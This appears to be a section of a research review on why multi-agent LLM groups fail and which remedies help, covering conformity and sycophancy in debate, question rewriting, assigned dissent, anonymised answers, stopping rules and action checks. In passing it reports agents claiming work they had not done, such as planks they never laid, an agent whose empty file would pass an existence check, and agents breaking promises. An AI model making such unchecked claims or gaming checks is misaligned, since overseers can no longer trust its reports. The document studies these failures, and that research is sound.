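κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

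Kim and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 between annotators. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, this means they agreed in 94 per cent of cases. That is high for labels of this kind, so people trained on the scheme can apply it consistently.

In the later figures that Meiklejohn reports, repeated steps and missed stopping conditions together account for more than a quarter of failures, which fits the idea that many groups keep working without making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives the same percentages for both, to the decimal, as rates in its own runs. These are almost certainly the original figures and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

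These percentages are shares of labelled failures and don't measure time or money. An agent that opens the same file twice and two agents that exchange thanks for 60 turns could each get one label for repetition. A researcher measuring wasted effort should also count the tokens in each labelled stretch.

Labels from failed runs can't show what causes failure either, because successful runs may contain the same behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, repeated steps in successful runs too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also studies only incorrect runs. It sensibly allows several labels per run, since one failure often has several causes.

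MAST may also fit societies less well than teams. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues developed it on systems whose agents shared a workspace and a central controller. It argues that some failure types, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. This seems too strong, because an agent can still repeat its own steps. But in a town where Ana and Bo each test the river bank because neither knows what the other has done, "repeated step" would be a misleading label, since the problem is missing communication.

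### When there is no agreed goal

Most of these measures assume that someone has defined success in advance. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks have clear objectives, which real agents often lack. The towns in Emergence World had no common goal, so its researchers recorded eleven separate indicators.

Researchers can measure follow-through without imposing an outside goal by using the agents' own decisions as milestones. When a town votes to build a bridge, the researcher immediately writes down what would be different in the world if the agents carried out the decision, such as 40 planks in place at the chosen site, and later checks for that change. Agents could score well by choosing trivial projects, so the researcher should also report how many decisions they made and how much work each required.

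#### Talk that pays off late

A short run can make useful planning look like waste. If the moderate group in the worked example does all its talking at the start and then works at a steady pace, it finishes nothing during its first 100,000 tokens and overtakes the silent group only after about 229,000. A researcher who stopped the run at 200,000 tokens would conclude that talking had hurt progress.

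The talkative group would overtake the silent one at about 963,000 tokens, just before the end. If it then had no further discussion, it would finish all 40 milestones by about 1.8 million tokens, well before either of the other groups. If it kept spending 70 per cent of its tokens on talk, it would have only 22 milestones after two million tokens, while the moderate group would have 32 if it also kept up its share of talk. The ratio of milestones to action tokens is therefore a poor way to rank finished runs, but it may help indicate what would happen if the talking stopped.

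Researchers can tell the two cases apart by plotting milestones against total tokens for the whole run, not just reporting the final number. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the Minecraft score rose until the seventh round, dropped sharply at the tenth and recovered by the twentieth. The test used only ten tasks, so some of this may be noise, but a study that stopped at ten rounds would have reached a different conclusion from one that stopped at seven.

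#### Judges that believe what they read

Model judges are convenient for open-ended work because they can assess almost any transcript, but transcripts are full of the agents' own claims. In the research scenario of *MultiAgentBench*, a group could reach a milestone by answering five questions about its proposal or by improving its earlier answers. A judge might credit a group that had only reworded its answers and said they were better.

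Agents often make unchecked statements. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) groups the failures of agents that have to work together on puzzles. The groups include 64 cases in which agents stated wrong counts without confirming them and 109 in which they moved without confirming the layout.

A researcher can test a judge by editing transcripts from successful runs. The researcher keeps every message, including the agent Bo's "I've laid ten planks", but changes the log so that Bo never laid them. If the score hardly changes, the judge was scoring the agents' claims, and the researcher should count the planks instead.

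## What reduces the failure, and at what cost?

Several remedies change how agents behave, but most have side effects that offset part of the benefit. Measures that stop agents from giving way to peers who are wrong also stop them from learning from peers who are right, and limits on conversation can prevent useful corrections. Checking actions is the obvious remedy for broken promises, but there is very little controlled evidence on how well it works. On questions with known answers, debate often does no better than agents who reconsider alone and then vote.

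### Rewriting the question

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, built a debate system that interrupts agents when they seem to be copying one another:

1. The agents answer separately, then exchange answers, explanations and confidence levels.
2. A program looks for warning signs. Agents may swap answers, adopt a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation, or stay deadlocked from one round to the next.
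3. If the program finds a warning sign, another model rewrites the question and the agents debate the new version.
4. A formula chooses the team's answer, favouring answers that agents held confidently and consistently.

The table shows results for a group of GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama 3 agents. The first two columns compare the full system with the same system without the rewriting. The last two columns compare the full system with ordinary debate, and add together the rounds before and after the interruption.

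| Questions | Accuracy without rewriting | Accuracy with rewriting | Rounds, ordinary debate | Rounds, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of books | 63% | 80% | 3.78 | 3.52 |
| Family relationships | 42% | 62% | 3.38 | 3.64 |
| Multi-step questions | 54% | 60% | 2.60 | 3.11 |
| Ethics | 70% | 78% | 2.10 | 2.59 |
| School maths | 88% | 96% | 2.37 | 2.83 |
| Trivia | 43% | 77% | 2.45 | 2.96 |

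Accuracy rose by an average of 15.5 points, but the system used fewer rounds on only one of the six sets. About 90 per cent of its debates had reached consensus after three rounds, compared with less than 70 per cent of ordinary debates. It therefore seems to have prevented long deadlocks while making the average debate slightly longer.

It's less clear that the accuracy came from reducing sycophancy. The rewriting model receives only the original question, not the debate, so it can't address these agents' particular mistakes, but it can make the question easier. In one family puzzle, Wayne and Johanna each have a son called Matthew, and the agents have to work out how Johanna is related to Wayne's father. The rewritten version states that Wayne is Johanna's husband, which the agents were supposed to work out. Giving the rewritten questions to a single agent would show how much the debate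 added.

Pitre and colleagues write that their system beat every alternative, but a single GPT-4o agent that refined its own answers and took a vote among them scored 64 per cent on the multi-step questions, four points more than their system. With only 100 questions per set, that difference could be due to chance. A bigger limitation for simulated societies is that the rewriting model learned from questions with known answers, and there is no known answer to a question such as which project a town should choose next.

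### Mixing agreeable and contrary agents

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tests eight versions of an agent's instructions. Level 1, the "troublemaker", has the agent put accuracy ahead of agreement. Level 8, the "peacemaker", has it please its peers even if that makes it less accurate. The paper tries every combination of levels in pairs of agents answering common-sense questions.

| Pair | Standard instructions | Worst combination | Best combination | Best single agent |
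|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

Even the best pairs did worse than one agent. They improved on standard instructions by only 0.3 and 1.1 points, and choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations will produce a small gain by luck alone.

The study recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. One of its three-agent groups did best with a mix, but the Qwen and Llama pair did best with two troublemakers. A safer recommendation is to avoid groups made up entirely of peacemakers, which was the worst arrangement for two Qwen agents.

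Adding a judge helped more than adjusting personalities. It raised the Qwen pair to 86.7 per cent and the mixed pair to 86.5, and the judge's agreeableness hardly mattered. Two agents without a judge can deadlock, so part of this improvement may come from breaking ties.

### Appointing a dissenter

A developer can also assign one agent to object. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) instructs a critic to point out errors in another agent's answer rather than asking whether it agrees, which removes the easy option of saying yes.

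Assigning agents to dissent can backfire or have little visible effect. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, assigned dissent helped GPT-4.1 groups but made Gemini 2.5 Flash groups much less accurate. Emergence World's mediator had instructions to provoke disagreement, yet the Claude town still approved almost everything. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes a related problem in human teams, citing research in which people struggled to argue for positions they didn't hold and their objections became superficial.

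Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when speaking up should help. It has three main quantities:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately too.
- *γ* is how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than to the wrong one.

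If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the small group with the right answer by:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The group grows only if this is above 1, which requires c to be below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate of withholding dissent is about 55 per cent. If agents withhold their dissent 30 per cent of the time, the correct minority grows by 27 per cent per round at first, but if they withhold it 80 per cent of the time, the minority shrinks by 28 per cent. If γ is zero or negative, speaking up can't correct the group, because agents who reconsider are no more likely to end up right.

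The experiments broadly support this. Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their critical rate. But when the researchers forced agents to voice their dissent, only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, gained more. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal. On one set of multi-step questions, γ was negative for every model.

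Mansuri and colleagues also found that switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning increased the gain from discussion. Reasoning models posted more often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. These agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the result may not hold in free conversation.

A lone dissenter may not be enough, even when it is right. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6 per cent with no right peer, 14.0 with one, 61.2 with two and 89.2 with three. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, by contrast, one right peer against three wrong ones strongly protected agents that had known the answer beforehand. A right peer may help an agent keep a right answer more than it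 helps an agent reach one, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

### Hiding who said what

In a standard debate, the prompt labels each earlier answer as the agent's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed those labels. They extended the urn model from their earlier proof so that a peer's answer can add a different number of balls from the agent's own. When an agent and its peer disagree, the chance that the agent follows the peer minus the chance that it keeps its own answer is:

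[(B_peer − B_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total balls

B is the number of balls already in the urn for each answer, and w is the number each new answer adds. Without labels, an agent has no obvious basis for weighting the two answers differently, so the second bracket should disappear.

On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B agents followed a disagreeing peer 80 per cent of the time and kept their own answer 19 per cent of the time. Without labels, they followed the peer 51 per cent of the time and kept their own answer 49 per cent. Removing the labels overcorrected Llama 3.1 8B, which went from favouring its peers' answers by 15 points to favouring its own by 16.

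The change also made the Qwen agents 64.3 per cent less likely to switch from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9 per cent less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a peer's right one. If the two situations are equally common, this is a net benefit as long as agents had been making bad switches more than about 0.23 times as often as good ones (0.149 ÷ 0.643).

Hao and colleagues tried to suppress agents' adoption of their peers' answers without using any knowledge of which answers were right. This reduced switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

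Developers who remove the labels should also make sure each agent can still see its own earlier answer. Ni and Zou (2026) found in *Silent Dissent* that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a unanimous majority on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. Anonymity also causes problems in a simulated society, where agents need names to know, for example, that Dee tested the river bank or that Bo still owes ten planks.

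### Using different models

Mixing agents that run on different models doesn't reliably improve accuracy, even though they should make different mistakes. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent was less accurate on common-sense questions than two Qwen agents or two Llama agents. On harder exam questions without a judge, three Qwen agents scored 72.1 per cent. Replacing one with a Llama agent raised the score slightly, to 73.0, and replacing two lowered it to 70.4.

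The stronger model can also have too much influence. In more than 2,500 simulated debates on contentious topics, *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that initially neutral agents tended to side with the larger group or with more capable agents. A mixed group may therefore repeat the strongest model's mistakes instead of correcting them. Emergence World's mixed town had the most recorded dissent but lost seven of its ten agents.

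Newer models aren't necessarily more independent. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed majorities more strictly and was less stubborn than the other models in its simulations. Changing how developers train models on human preferences may help, but it probably won't be enough, since Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same weakness in models without such training.

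### Ending the conversation sooner

Repetition is simpler to fix, because the harness can stop prompting the agents for replies. It can do this after a fixed number of turns, when an agent signals that it has nothing to add, or when the group has agreed.

Stopping at the first agreement is risky because agents sometimes agree by coincidence. Suppose four agents each choose between two bridge sites at random in every round. They will be unanimous in one round out of eight on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in five rounds is 49 per cent. If the harness waits for the same unanimous choice twice in a row, the chance of a false stop over the same five rounds falls to about 3 per cent. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes coincidental from stable agreement, and argues that a system should commit once agreement is stable enough, without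 waiting for redundant replies. Requiring stability only guards against chance agreement, since agents that copy one another will also look stable.

Stopping at the first agreement would have cut about five of the seven turns from most of Becker and colleagues' debates. It would also have prevented some of the later damage to good answers, but would have lost the late corrections, which were fewer. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, agents were least sycophantic in the first round and became less willing to defend right answers as the debate continued. The paper recommends a limit of two or three rounds.

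In tasks where agents are still exchanging new facts, it makes more sense to supply outside information or require agents to disclose what they know than to set a fixed limit. Compulsory disclosure worked well in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks. Groups also recovered from a wrong start more often than Mansuri and colleagues' model predicted, and they did so when hidden clues reached the shared evidence. Kong and colleagues disturbed conversations at random and found that meaningless input doesn't have this effect.

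Nobody seems to have compared a stopping rule, a turn limit and outside information on the same agents and tasks. Stopping a conversation also doesn't make the agents act, so a group that reaches its message limit may do nothing.

### Making agents act before they talk again

To deal with broken promises, a harness could require a checked action before it allows more discussion. In the bridge example, it would work like this:

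1. When Bo promises ten planks, the harness records his name, the number of planks and a deadline.
2. At the deadline, it compares the plank count with the promise.
3. If planks are missing, Bo loses access to the message tool until he has laid them.

A group-wide quota is simpler still. If the agents must spend a turn laying a plank after every four messages, they will lay 40 planks in 200 turns, enough to finish the bridge. With five messages per plank, they would lay only 33.

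The closest evidence for such rules comes from Moltbook, where an enforced cap on new agents' activity worked immediately but an instruction to reply to comments had no visible effect. A cap only prevents actions, though, and compelling useful ones is much harder. More encouragingly, Altera's Minecraft agents paid roughly the tax they owed after receiving a signal that it was due. Altera's shared decision module for speech and action remains untested.

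Requiring agents to produce something can lead them to produce something useless. The AI Village agent that created an empty contact file would have passed a check for whether the file existed. The check has to cover the contents, but even then it would accept forty planks on soft ground. Preventing agents from messaging each other can also do harm, because the programming agents in *CooperBench* used messages to avoid conflicting edits.

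Another option is a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results. In Kim and colleagues' large comparison, teams with a coordinator succeeded, on average, about as often as teams of equals, and a single agent did as well with about a quarter as many turns. Anthropic's shop manager approved most of the requests it was supposed to control, whereas an agent with its own clearly defined job did well. This suggests that dividing the work may matter more than adding a coordinator.

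Most such comparisons can't isolate the effect of authority. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out that earlier studies varied whole systems instead of keeping the agents the same and changing a single line of authority. For action requirements, no one yet seems to have compared even whole societies with and without the rule.

### Would fewer agents, or silent ones, do better?

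Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 exam questions and let them revise their answers once on questions where they disagreed. The group's answer was the majority vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.1% | 700 |
| Five agents vote | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Five agents reconsider alone, then vote | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Five agents see one another's answers, then vote | 77.2% | 4,522 |
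| Five agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Reading the others' reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens than reconsidering alone and gave the same accuracy. Each method got 107 group answers right that the other got wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* also favours isolated self-correction over debate. The objection is therefore largely right for ordinary exam questions, and one agent may be the best choice if a gain of two points doesn't justify using at least six times as many tokens.

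Using several agents helps more when they start with different information. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench, where each agent's clue rules out an option, but small gains on medical cases and multi-step questions. A single agent with all the facts still does better than a group on HiddenBench. A group therefore makes most sense when no single agent can be given all the facts, perhaps because they are private or the agents are in different locations.

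Agents can also help by searching in parallel, and they may not need to talk much to do so. In Kim and colleagues' financial analysis tasks, teams whose agents did not communicate achieved most of the gain over a single agent.

For longer tasks in changing environments, *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) argues for a middle course in which agents exchange information but decide independently. This preserves some variety, which helps the group explore more strategies and cope better with shocks. In the bridge example, Dee would report that the bank is soft, and each agent would choose a site without first seeing the others' choices. They would still have to agree on one site before building.

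Banning all communication would not work in some societies. Agents in Emergence World depended on their peers' votes for credits, so they would have starved under such a ban.
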